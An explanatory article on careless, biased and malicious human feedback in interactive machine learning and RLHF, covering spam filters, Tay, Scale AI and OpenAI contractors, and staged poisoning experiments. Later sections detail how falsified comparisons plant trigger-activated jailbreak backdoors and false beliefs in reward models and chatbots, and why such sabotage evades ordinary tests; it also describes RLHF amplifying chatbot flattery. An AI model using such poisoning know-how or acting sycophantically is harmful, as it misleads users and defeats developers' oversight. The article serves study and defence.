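# Biased and malicious annotators in interactive machine learning, and repeated judgements as a safeguard

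## How do human judgements train a machine, and how can they go wrong?

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. People often supply those examples by labelling photographs, marking emails as junk, or picking the better of two answers from a chatbot. An annotator is anyone whose labels, rankings or ratings a system learns from, whether they are paid for the work or just use the product.

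Traditionally, annotators label a dataset, engineers train a model on it, and the annotators have no further role. In interactive machine learning, people respond to a system's outputs and their responses change the system. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes these updates as rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model changes immediately, in one respect, and only a little. One of its examples is Crayons, an image tool from 2003. A user brushes over part of a photograph to mark it as foreground or background, the program divides the whole picture again, and the user paints again wherever the result is wrong. *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) calls the process "co-adaptive" because user and model alter each other's behaviour, and contrasts it with methods that fix all the training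 data in advance.

In interactive machine learning, people's judgements change the model, the model produces new outputs, and people judge those in turn. A wrong judgement therefore affects both the model and the outputs people judge later. By contrast, a wrong label in a fixed dataset doesn't affect the rest of the data, and an engineer who finds it can delete it and retrain the model.

### One click in a spam filter

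When a Gmail user clicks "Not spam" on a gardening club's newsletter, the message returns to the inbox and the click becomes evidence for the spam filter. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) explains that Google's filters learn from such actions and combine them with other signals, including the sender's IP address and whether a bulk sender has authenticated itself.

SpamBayes, a simple spam filter used as the test case in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), breaks messages into words and learns which words go with spam. When a user marks a newsletter about seedlings and a raffle as "not spam", the filter moves it from its spam examples to its wanted ones. At the next retraining, "seedlings" and "raffle" count a little less towards spam, so more messages of that kind reach inboxes, where other people can keep or report them. Those reports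 become training data for the next round. According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, Gmail identifies similar emails more efficiently as a user reports more of them.

The click does not record why someone made it. The filter receives the same signal from a club member who wants the newsletter, a commuter whose thumb slipped, and a spammer who sent the message to his own account.

### One comparison in a chatbot

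Chatbot developers use a longer method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a classic account, describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the engineers trained a language model to imitate those answers. Three steps followed.

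1. **Comparison.** The model produced between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a contractor ranked them. Each ranking breaks down into preference comparisons, judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Nine ranked answers yield 36 comparisons, so a contractor who misread the prompt could put dozens of related errors into the data at one sitting.
2. **Reward model.** From rankings on some 33,000 prompts the engineers trained a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number: a prediction of how much people would like that answer.
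3. **Optimisation.** The chatbot answered fresh prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot so that high-scoring answers became more likely. A penalty held it near its starting point. No human judged anything at this stage, so the reward model's mistakes went straight into the chatbot's training.

Developers can repeat the steps, collecting new comparisons of the newest chatbot's answers each time. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this online RLHF, in contrast to offline RLHF, which uses one set of comparisons collected beforehand. Only online RLHF is a full feedback loop, because the chatbot's answers affect the comparisons used to train it next.

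The reward model turns scores into predictions by a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which *RENEW* (2026) writes in two equivalent ways. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

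Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the annotators' choices. If 73 annotators in 100 pick A over B, A's score settles about 1 above B's. A surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. If the model already gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, a single click for B moves the scores about 2.7 times as much as a click for A, even if the click for B was a mistake.

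*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting quality score "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". A winning answer may only be the less bad of two. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that people's preferences drift while they label, depend on framing, and have several dimensions that the formula reduces to one. InstructGPT's contractors, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of their disagreement came from error and some from taste, and a comparison alone does not distinguish the two.

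Since 2022, developers have also begun using judgements from other AI models, and automatic checks where an answer is provably right or wrong. But professional workforces still produce preference data for the most popular chatbots, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which includes material from 2026. The balance between human and AI judgements in training the latest models is not public.

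### Where bad feedback comes from

Some labels are wrong through no one's fault, because the item itself is ambiguous. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where the grammar allows either the bird or the cage to be the one that talks. They also trace errors to lasting traits of the annotator and to passing lapses. When choosing safeguards, it helps to divide the human causes into four.

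Careless annotators could judge correctly but are tired, distracted or in a hurry. Poorly trained annotators try but lack the knowledge or instructions they need, such as laypeople labelling medical scans. Biased annotators favour one label over another, often without noticing, regardless of which label fits the item; Chew and colleagues mention strong prior beliefs and ideology. Malicious annotators, unlike the others, give false answers on purpose. Security researchers call it data poisoning when someone deliberately supplies false training data to change what a model learns. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that spammers had tried this on Gmail by marking spam as "not spam" in bulk.

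One person can fit several of these descriptions. For example, a paid annotator comparing chatbot answers about pension reform at the end of a long shift might skim them (carelessness), misunderstand the rule that length should not count (poor training), and, when in doubt, pick the answer that sounds like his own party (bias). Choosing only one of these labels for him is unhelpful, because a reminder to slow down would correct his carelessness but not his misunderstanding of the rule or his bias.

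### The shape of an error

What a model learns from bad feedback depends more on the pattern of the mistakes than on the annotator's motive. Random errors tend to cancel out when many judgements are combined, but systematic errors do not, because they lean the same way across items or annotators. A targeted error is a narrow kind of systematic error that changes how the system treats one sender, product or subject and leaves nearly everything else correct. Barreno and colleagues describe a spectrum from targeted to indiscriminate attacks, but targeted errors are worth naming separately because they barely change a system's overall accuracy.

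An annotator's motive does not reliably predict whether their errors will be random or systematic. A bored annotator who clicks anywhere makes random errors. One who always clicks the left-hand answer makes systematic errors, unless the software shuffles the answers, which makes the errors random. Well-meaning annotators can also make systematic errors. Amershi and colleagues recount experiments in which people trained a simulated frog to reach water by rewarding its moves. People give more praise than criticism, and many learning programs responded by avoiding the water, because such programs maximise the total reward they expect over the long run, and reaching the water ended the exercise and therefore the praise. Each piece of praise would have looked reasonable on its own.

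Two datasets with the same 10% error rate can affect a reward model very differently. Take an invented example of 1,000 comparisons, 100 on each of ten subjects, each between an accurate answer and an inaccurate one. In the first dataset, the 100 wrong choices fall at random, about ten to a subject. The accurate answer still wins by roughly 90 to 10 on every subject, which by the formula above is a score difference of about 2.2 in its favour. That difference is smaller than it should be, but the reward model still ranks the answers correctly on every subject. In the second dataset, all 100 comparisons about vaccines are wrong and the rest are right. A reward model that can distinguish the subjects now scores inaccurate vaccine answers above accurate ones, and the optimisation step trains the chatbot to produce them. Collecting ten times as much data of the same kind would make the first model's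 scores more stable, but it would also reinforce the second model's error about vaccines.

Experiments support the first half of this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced part of a reward model's training labels with random ones and tested the resulting model on RewardBench, a standard test on which guessing scores about 50%.

With a quarter of the labels random, it scored 80.4%, close to the result on clean data. The score fell to 75.7% with half random and was still 72.2% with three quarters random. Scores on safety questions barely changed between a quarter random (88.5%) and half random (87.8%), then dropped to 74.3% at three quarters. Scores on subtle conversational distinctions were lower throughout and fell at each step, from 67.8% to 63.6% to 54.8%.

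Human mistakes are seldom random. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, from 2022, found that models' tolerance for random errors does not extend to the errors people really make, because those follow features of the text and a model can learn them. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, had already warned that when disagreement between annotators has a pattern, a model that learns the pattern can look better in tests than it is. If the same people labelled the test items, the model can score points for repeating their mistakes.

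### How a loop makes an error grow

Feedback loops are meant to correct errors, and often they do. Users of Crayons, for example, went straight to the parts of the picture that the program had got wrong. But a loop corrects only the errors that people see and recognise, so it can miss those that look right or that the system doesn't show.

In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson built a system that could train on its own unnoticed mistakes as if a person had approved them. Eighteen volunteers labelled pictures of cats and dogs, with one, three, six or nine pictures on each screen and four seconds per screen. Once the system had learned enough to guess, it pre-selected a label for every picture. If a volunteer left a guess unchanged, whether through agreement or lack of time, the system treated it as a human label and trained on it. In the version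 that showed every picture, accuracy on new images fell steadily as the number of pictures per screen increased. The study does not separate the harm caused by recycled guesses from the harm caused by haste.

In RLHF, optimisation can amplify a slight bias in annotators' judgements even in the first round. Suppose annotators prefer a flattering answer to an equally accurate plain one 55 times in 100, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.2. Training penalises the chatbot for drifting from the starting model, and β is the weight of that penalty. Fully optimising the score under this penalty multiplies the original odds of flattery by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. If β is 0.1, a chatbot that originally flattered in half its answers ends up flattering in 88% of them.

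Suppose the developers now collect new comparisons from this chatbot, each between two answers to the same prompt. Only 21 pairs in 100 set a flattering answer against a plain one, down from 50, so annotators who dislike flattery have fewer than half as many chances to vote against it. The effect of a second round of optimisation depends on which model the penalty refers to. If it still refers to the original model, as it did for InstructGPT, the same lean leaves flattery at 88%. If it refers to the newest chatbot, flattery rises to 98%.

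Spam filters have a simpler version of the problem. Recipients see the junk that a filter wrongly lets through and can complain, but few open the spam folder to look for a newsletter it wrongly hid, so that mistake often goes uncorrected. Errors can also spread from one machine to others. Scheutz notes in *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning* that when machines share what they have learned, teaching one can mean teaching all of them.

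### Paid annotators and users

A developer's ability to prevent this depends heavily on who is judging. A company chooses its paid annotators. OpenAI, for example, gave InstructGPT's contractors a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A company can also slip in items with known answers, ask several people to judge the same item, and stop giving work to anyone who does it badly.

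Users decide for themselves what to rate, they have read no guidelines, and one person may hold many accounts. Usually only one user sees a given chatbot answer, so there is no second opinion to compare. A developer can limit the influence of each account, as Bursztein advises, and check a rating against other evidence before acting on it.

Users know what they wanted, whereas paid annotators have to guess. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors, reading only a prompt, might misjudge what its writer wanted. The gardening club's member knows without training that the newsletter is welcome, and no contractor could judge that better.

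## Which cases of careless or malicious feedback are documented?

Proving that bad feedback damaged a system requires showing that people gave bad feedback, that the system trained on it, and that the system behaved worse as a result. Most of the public evidence covers only the first point. The cases below involve users first, then paid annotators.

### Microsoft's Tay

On Wednesday 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American and talked to anyone who messaged it on Twitter, Kik or GroupMe. Microsoft said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within hours it was saying that Hitler was right and agreeing that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were probably an inside job. It signed off just after midnight. The case is documented because Tay posted its replies in public and users shared screenshots.

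People usually say that trolls taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be racist. The Adversarial Threat Matrix's *Case studies page*, part of a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, lists the episode as "Tay Poisoning" and cites only Microsoft's blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). In that post, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the tweets and admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He didn't explain what the attackers had exploited, so the post leaves open whether Tay learned the racism from them. A day earlier, Microsoft had told Business Insider that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns", and that they reflected the conversations some people were having with it.

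A blogger with experience in software development found a simpler mechanism in Tay's response to the instruction "repeat after me" (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016). The blogger reconstructed the day from tweets and from posts on 4chan, a message board where many users enjoy provoking people. A thread about Tay opened there at 11:00, and for almost six hours its members baited the bot more or less at random. This produced some laughs but, as far as the blogger could see, did not corrupt Tay. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would obey the instruction, and five minutes later someone posted directions on 4chan. Anyone could then make Tay post a sentence of their choosing and circulate the screenshot as Tay's opinion.

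The blogger first assumed that Tay had learned these sentences and would reuse them, but withdrew the claim after looking for an example and finding none. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), which drew on a search of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets, also attributed many of the nastiest ones to simple copying.

Some of Tay's offensive tweets were not copies. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The Verge took this as a sign that Tay was learning from some of the abuse. The blogger thought it looked like an ordinary failure of text generation, in which a program trained on a lot of text joins related words into a nonsensical sentence. Microsoft had built Tay from public data, so the link between Hitler and atheism could have been there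 before any troll spoke to it.

Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and said it loved feminism within the same 15 hours. If the trolls had moved the model steadily in one direction, its later tweets should have been more consistent.

Others were more confident that Tay had learned from users. According to a March 2016 article stored in the AI Incident Database, Tay began by repeating what trolls told it and soon made offensive remarks without prompting. Tay may have learned to do this from users, but its original training data could also have produced the unprompted remarks, so they are weak evidence of learning. A good test would compare how Tay's Wednesday morning and Wednesday night versions answered the same questions, but no such comparison is public. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* was more accurate in calling it unclear how much Tay had learned.

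Tay is known to have published abuse to a large audience, much of it dictated word for word, and Microsoft had to delete tweets, block users and withdraw the product. The abuse may also have changed the model, but this is only suspected. Removing the "repeat after me" command would have stopped the dictated tweets, but it would not have stopped the model from learning from hostile users, if it was doing so.

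Chatbots can learn abusive language from users. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose small chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after its release. The developer traced the change through the logs to one particularly vitriolic person. The bot improved as it kept running and picked up other language, but months later it still occasionally said something racist. This is one programmer's recollection on a web forum, but unlike the Tay record, it includes a check of the logs by someone who could connect the bot's behaviour to its source.

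### Gmail and other mail services

The people who attacked Tay mostly wanted entertainment. Spammers who attack mail filters want their messages delivered, so they have a reason to keep trying and avoid detection.

Google's Bursztein described how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly submitted bulk "not spam" reports on Gmail. Google saw at least four large attempts to skew the filter this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, which he illustrated with a chart of the activity. Because the evidence comes from the company that runs the filter, there is little reason to doubt that the attacks took place. But he did not say how much extra spam reached inboxes, or whether any of the four attempts affected the filter at all.

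He also described the reverse, in which attackers use feedback to bury something legitimate. In 2017, a group of 4chan users tried to sink the CNN app in Apple's and Google's app stores by leaving thousands of one-star ratings.

An older case comes closer to showing harm. In June 2010 Microsoft sued a Connecticut man, Boris Mizhen, and several companies over spam sent to users of Hotmail, its webmail service. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) says Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark the spam as legitimate by hand. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports that, according to the complaint, they moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day out of junk folders. An associate then allegedly contacted Microsoft, cited the statistics as proof that recipients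 wanted the messages, and persuaded the company to unblock them.

If the complaint is right, the false feedback distorted the filter's statistics and misled the staff who read them. It would also have been hard to spot in any single account, because 200,000 clicks a day spread over two million accounts is one click per account every ten days, fewer than many honest users make. These are a plaintiff's allegations, not a court's findings. Mizhen, who had agreed to pay $2 million to settle an earlier Microsoft spam suit, did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment.

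In an independent study, *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) analysed four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. They grouped accounts by behaviour and identified 1.1 million that were probably compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. This method was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which were designed to catch accounts that send spam and can miss accounts that only vote.

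The researchers also explained that the false votes help spammers keep sending from the same address for longer. That makes harm to recipients very plausible, although the published summary gives the number of suspicious accounts, not the amount of additional spam people received.

### Scale AI's work for Google

Companies have more control over paid annotators than over users. The best-documented failure of that control was at Scale AI, which supplies human-labelled data to AI developers. In June 2025, Sam Blum reported in the magazine Inc. on internal documents from Scale's "Bulba Experts" project. Bulba was a code name for Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini.

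The project was meant to give Google the judgement of specialists. According to the documents, contributors flooded it between March 2023 and April 2024 with what Scale called spam, which included gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes Blum's findings in detail. The contributors were independent contractors working through Remotasks and Outlier, which Scale owns. Many lacked the required advanced degrees, and some were paid for nonsense because the reviewers could not catch everyone. Some whom Scale caught returned by using a VPN to hide their location.

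One former worker, who had managed a queue of submissions, said that nobody ran background checks or verified degrees, and recalled that the team assigning the work once "dumped 800 spammers" on the queue, who then spammed every task in it. Another said that Scale had "hired everybody who could breathe". ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) advises caution about such testimony because former workers may have grievances. Even without the testimony, the documents indicate that bad work was not rare, because Scale wrote memos about removing contributors from Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, and advised supervisors to run submissions through a detector of chatbot-written text.

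Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Much of what Blum found could be true even if those safeguards worked, since Scale could have paid a contractor for gibberish and then removed it before delivery, bearing the loss itself. The former queue manager's claim that there were too few people to track down the spammers suggests that some of the gibberish got through, but it doesn't show how much, or whether Google had checks of its own.

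The documents establish a large volume of worthless work, some of it paid for, but damage to Google's models is only suspected. In the passage that ArnoldIT quotes, the Inc. article only "raises the question" of whether unqualified workers muddied Google's data. Landymore wonders whether the spam helps explain the poor quality of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above search results, but offers no evidence connecting the two.

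The contributors also seem to have been motivated by money. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer to get paid sooner has no interest in what Gemini learns. Most of these people were careless or unqualified. Those who knowingly passed off nonsense as expert work were defrauding Scale, but nothing in the reporting suggests that they wanted to steer the model.

Scale also left some project files open to sabotage. Business Insider found that the company managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs, and reviewed 85 of them, totaling thousands of pages. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the material included instructions and training data, anyone with the link could open it, and some files were editable. An outsider who changed a line in the instructions could have caused every honest contractor on a project to make the same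 error, though this access is not evidence that anyone did so.

Raters who aren't cheating can still give poor feedback if they don't know the subject. Google once let contractors who rated Gemini's answers skip prompts outside their expertise, but later told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked expertise in the subject. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports this from guidance seen by TechCrunch. It also reports that one contractor objected, because they thought skipping was a way to pass a prompt to someone who knew more. Google replied that the ratings did not directly affect its algorithms.

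In 2025 The Guardian interviewed ten current and former raters who had worked on Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. A passage of the report quoted on Hacker News describes a worker who had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer without being an expert, and who was haunted by the task afterwards. Even a conscientious annotator may get the answer wrong in that position. The reporting shows that companies gave people such tasks, but not how the answers affected the product.

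### Contractors on OpenAI's projects

Contractors are now commonly fired for the shortcut that some of Scale's contributors took. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who work on OpenAI projects. Such projects can involve more than ten thousand people. In one of them, Project Lily, contractors read real users' conversations with ChatGPT and rate and criticise the answers, checking among other things that ChatGPT is not too flattering.

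Two of the three contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI to do this work. One called it the surest way to be thrown off a project and said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to doing it and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor said they had needed "a little boost", felt no joy in the job, and did not consider themselves a bad worker.

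Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Mercor confirmed that its contracts forbid using language models on projects and that it removes anyone it finds doing so. OpenAI declined to comment. The dismissals are about as well established as reporting based on anonymous contractors can be, since they are supported by documents, several witnesses and an employer's confirmation of the policy. The number of people who have done the same without being caught is unknown.

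Other contractors check the work for AI-written text. They are told not to use AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable, although Scale advised its supervisors to use it. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and suspiciously fast work. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern and not tell suspects what gave them away, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Contractors also post examples in chat channels to ask each other whether the text is AI-written, and one said that the answer is usually yes.

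A company that pays for human ratings wants to know what people think. If a contractor asks a chatbot instead, the company gets a chatbot's opinion labelled as a person's, and if many contractors consult the same chatbot, they will repeat the same mistakes. Cox connects the practice to "model collapse", the decline in quality that can follow when models train on AI-generated text. The article gives no evidence that contractors' shortcuts have caused this in an OpenAI model. Developers also use AI judgements on purpose, but then they know which judgements came from an AI and can check them separately.

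A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random without paying attention, and at other times deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026) includes the rest of the quotation, in which the contractor doubts that this makes much difference, since hundreds of other people rate answers too, but says it feels like "getting paid to make AI worse". Cox does not say which companies' models were involved, so the admission is not evidence of sabotage at OpenAI.

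The doubt is reasonable for sabotage of this kind. Suppose 200 annotators share the work equally and each normally picks the better answer 90% of the time. If one starts reversing every choice, the share of correct choices in the whole dataset falls from 90% to 89.6%. A drop that small, spread over every subject, would be difficult to detect in the finished model. A saboteur who reversed only the comparisons on one narrow subject could have more effect there, especially if few other people judged it. The fourth contractor does not claim to have tried this.

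### Why sabotage could go unnoticed

Carelessness and shortcuts by paid annotators are well documented. Proven cases of a hostile paid annotator damaging a released model are hard to find, and the fourth contractor admitted intent but gave no evidence of any effect. Feedback has made released chatbots worse, but OpenAI did not attribute the best-known example, GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, to hostile raters. Sabotage may be rare or ineffective, but there are also reasons to expect that it would leave little evidence even if it worked.

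Most of the known cases involve written work. Gibberish is obvious, and reviewers can learn to recognise the habits of chatbot prose. A preference comparison contains no writing to examine, so the fourth contractor's deliberate wrong choices would look like honest ones. The reviewers in Cox's article could check only the time taken and the pattern over many items, and a patient saboteur can control both.

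Agreement rates are a noisy sign of sabotage. If honest annotators agree 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors did, a saboteur with the same judgement who reverses one choice in five would agree with an honest colleague about 64% of the time. Over 50 shared comparisons, an honest annotator would match the colleague on 36 or 37 and the saboteur on about 32. But roughly one honest annotator in ten would score 32 or lower by chance, so in a workforce of ten thousand, about a thousand honest people would look as suspicious as the saboteur. A longer record would separate them better, if the company pays for enough duplicate judgements to build one.

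Testing the finished model may not help either, because a chatbot that gives poor answers on some subject might have learned them at any stage of its training. To blame one annotator with confidence, engineers would have to remove that person's judgements, retrain the model and compare the results. They would do this only if they already suspected someone and had kept a record of who judged what. Even a good record may point to the wrong person, since some account holders let others do the work and split the wage, as AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes.

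Tay's failure was visible within hours because the bot answered in public. Most feedback on chatbots goes through private companies, and the public learned of the problems at Scale and on OpenAI's projects because people leaked documents or talked to reporters. Tracing a bad answer from Gemini back to a bad contractor would have taken Scale's records of what its contractors submitted and what it filtered out, as well as Google's records of what its model trained on and how the model behaved afterwards. Neither company had much to gain from publishing the result.

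## How much can a few malicious annotators change?

Because real sabotage is hard to trace, researchers stage it. They take a set of honest judgements, falsify some of them, then compare a model trained on the altered set with one trained on the original. Nobody has published this comparison for Tay or Gemini. The staged experiments use smaller models and usually leave out the checks a company might run.

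Most of these experiments plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret word or phrase, called the trigger. A backdoor uses bad judgements much more efficiently than general sabotage does, because judgements that barely change a dataset's overall accuracy can have a large effect on the model's responses to prompts that contain the trigger.

### Annotators who write the prompts and judge the answers

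Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who wants a chatbot to refuse harmful requests except when they contain a trigger. They used public data from the AI company Anthropic, in which people wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and then picked the less harmful of two answers to their own prompts. They chose some of these comparisons at random, added a trigger to the prompt and reversed the choice, so that the more harmful answer counted as the preferred one.

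They then measured how often a reward model gave the safer answer the higher score. These results are for the smaller of their two reward models, which had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Share of comparisons falsified | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy on prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
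| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

At both model sizes, falsifying 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) cut accuracy on triggered prompts from about 75% to 44%, slightly worse than chance. With 5% falsified, the model scored the harmful answer higher in 72% of triggered pairs, and falsifying more had little further effect.

Ordinary tests miss the change because a developer who doesn't know the trigger tests the reward model on prompts without it, and on those prompts the poisoned versions did as well as the clean one (middle column). Searching the data for harmful prompts wouldn't help, because this kind of dataset consists of them. A developer also couldn't easily guess the trigger, since the attack worked with every trigger the researchers tried.

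The finished chatbot was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained chatbots with the poisoned reward models and tested them on 224 prompts. The backdoor appeared only if they had falsified about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100.

The optimisation step is hard to corrupt because the attacker has no direct control over it. A harmful answer can earn a high score only if the chatbot produces one, and a chatbot that usually avoids such answers will seldom do so, especially if few of the training prompts contain the trigger. When it does, a reward model that only slightly favours harm reinforces the answer weakly, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model counteracts this. More false labels help the attacker by making the reward model more confident and by adding prompts that contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates false labels because it already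 has to cope with frequent disagreement among honest annotators.

Falsifying a smaller share of the comparisons, 3%, was enough for the attack to succeed if the researchers ran the optimisation step over the prompts twice. It was also enough if they falsified only comparisons about murder, but that backdoor worked poorly on other harmful subjects.

If an annotator needed two minutes to write a prompt and judge the answers, they would complete 240 comparisons in an eight-hour day. At that pace, the 212 false comparisons that misled the reward model would take less than a day, and the 2,100 needed for the chatbot would take about nine days. In a dataset of a million comparisons, however, 5% would be 50,000 comparisons, which would take one person about 208 days. With a small workforce, a few annotators could still supply that share. If InstructGPT's 40 contractors had divided the work equally,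 two of them would have supplied 5% of it.

These figures are for a process without defences. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts to train the reward model and the chatbot. They noted that a sensible precaution would be to have one person write the prompt and another judge the answers.

### Why the training method matters

Later experiments suggest that the 5% figure depends heavily on the rest of the training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned each stage separately, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Falsifying 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect by itself. The attack worked on the larger models if the researchers had also planted the trigger in the example answers that the chatbot imitated earlier, by falsifying about 90 (2%) of the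 examples of refusals. Those 90 examples were also harmless by themselves, because honest RLHF switched the planted behaviour off. A company that tested each dataset separately could therefore conclude that both were safe.

This casts some doubt on the earlier result. Rando and Tramèr had also included their false comparisons in the imitation stage, for simplicity, although they reported that the attack worked without this. The combined attack also needs coordination. When Sanderson and colleagues used different triggers in the two stages, as two attackers unaware of each other would, the false comparisons had almost no effect.

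Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used alternative to RLHF, was easier to attack. It has no reward model and trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, making each winning answer more likely relative to the losing one, so a false judgement affects the chatbot directly. With 1.5% of the comparisons falsified, a small chatbot complied with 92.8% of harmful requests containing the trigger, and with 2% it complied with all of them. In a dataset the size of the one Rando and Tramèr used, 1.5% is about 640 comparisons.

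Even under DPO, a model can learn a false preference without acting on it much. In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons were false. After training, two models favoured the attacker's answer in about 99% of those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts. DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another, but the model may still rarely write the higher-ranked answer.

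### Annotators who can only choose between answers

Many paid annotators judge prompts and answers that they didn't write, so they cannot insert a trigger. They can still push a model in a general direction. For example, RankPoison, an attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, reverses choices so that longer answers are chosen more often.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, repeated it on models trained with DPO. Reversing 5% of the choices lengthened the models' answers by 25% to 163% on average, depending on the model and dataset. The larger dataset held 160,800 comparisons, so 5% meant 8,040 reversals.

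The researchers mainly asked how few labels an attacker would need to reverse. A reward model reduces each answer to a few thousand numerical features, and a large dataset contains many more comparisons than that, so many different sets of labels would train the same reward model. With the researchers' method, the attacker can find the set closest to the honest labels and reverse only the labels that differ.

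This reduced the number of reversals by 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and by 20% to 30% on the one with 160,800. It made no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, which had fewer comparisons than features. In some cases, using fewer reversals weakened the attack. In one of them, the answers became 27% longer instead of 55%.

Even with the largest reduction, an attacker must still reverse about 5,600 labels. The attacker also needs access to the whole dataset and the ability to change any label in it. An annotator sees only the items assigned to them, so these results fit a corrupt employee with database access better than a malicious contractor.

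### Users who can only write prompts and vote

A chatbot's users have less control than a paid annotator in some ways, since they cannot edit its answers or add to the training data directly. But they can ask it anything and vote on its answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, MIT, 2025, since revised) tested whether this is enough to teach a model something false.

The attacker steers the model towards answers that sometimes contain a false claim and votes for those answers. The researchers simulated such votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model using KTO, a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

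One false claim was that an invented animal exists. The model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice tests before the attack. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, it chose the claim 51% of the time with one version of the attack and 65% with another. It chose false but plausible financial news 80.7% of the time after poisoning, but it had already done so 34% of the time before. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer relying on that test would not have detected the attack.

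The multiple-choice results are weaker than they look, because each question about the animal had two options and random guessing would pick the false one half the time. A score of 51% shows that the model no longer chose the true option more often than chance, and 65% shows only a moderate preference for the false one.

The attack mostly failed when the researchers asked open questions, such as what the animal was. The model went back to its original answers about both the invented animal and the financial news when trained on datasets of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40% poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of its answers.

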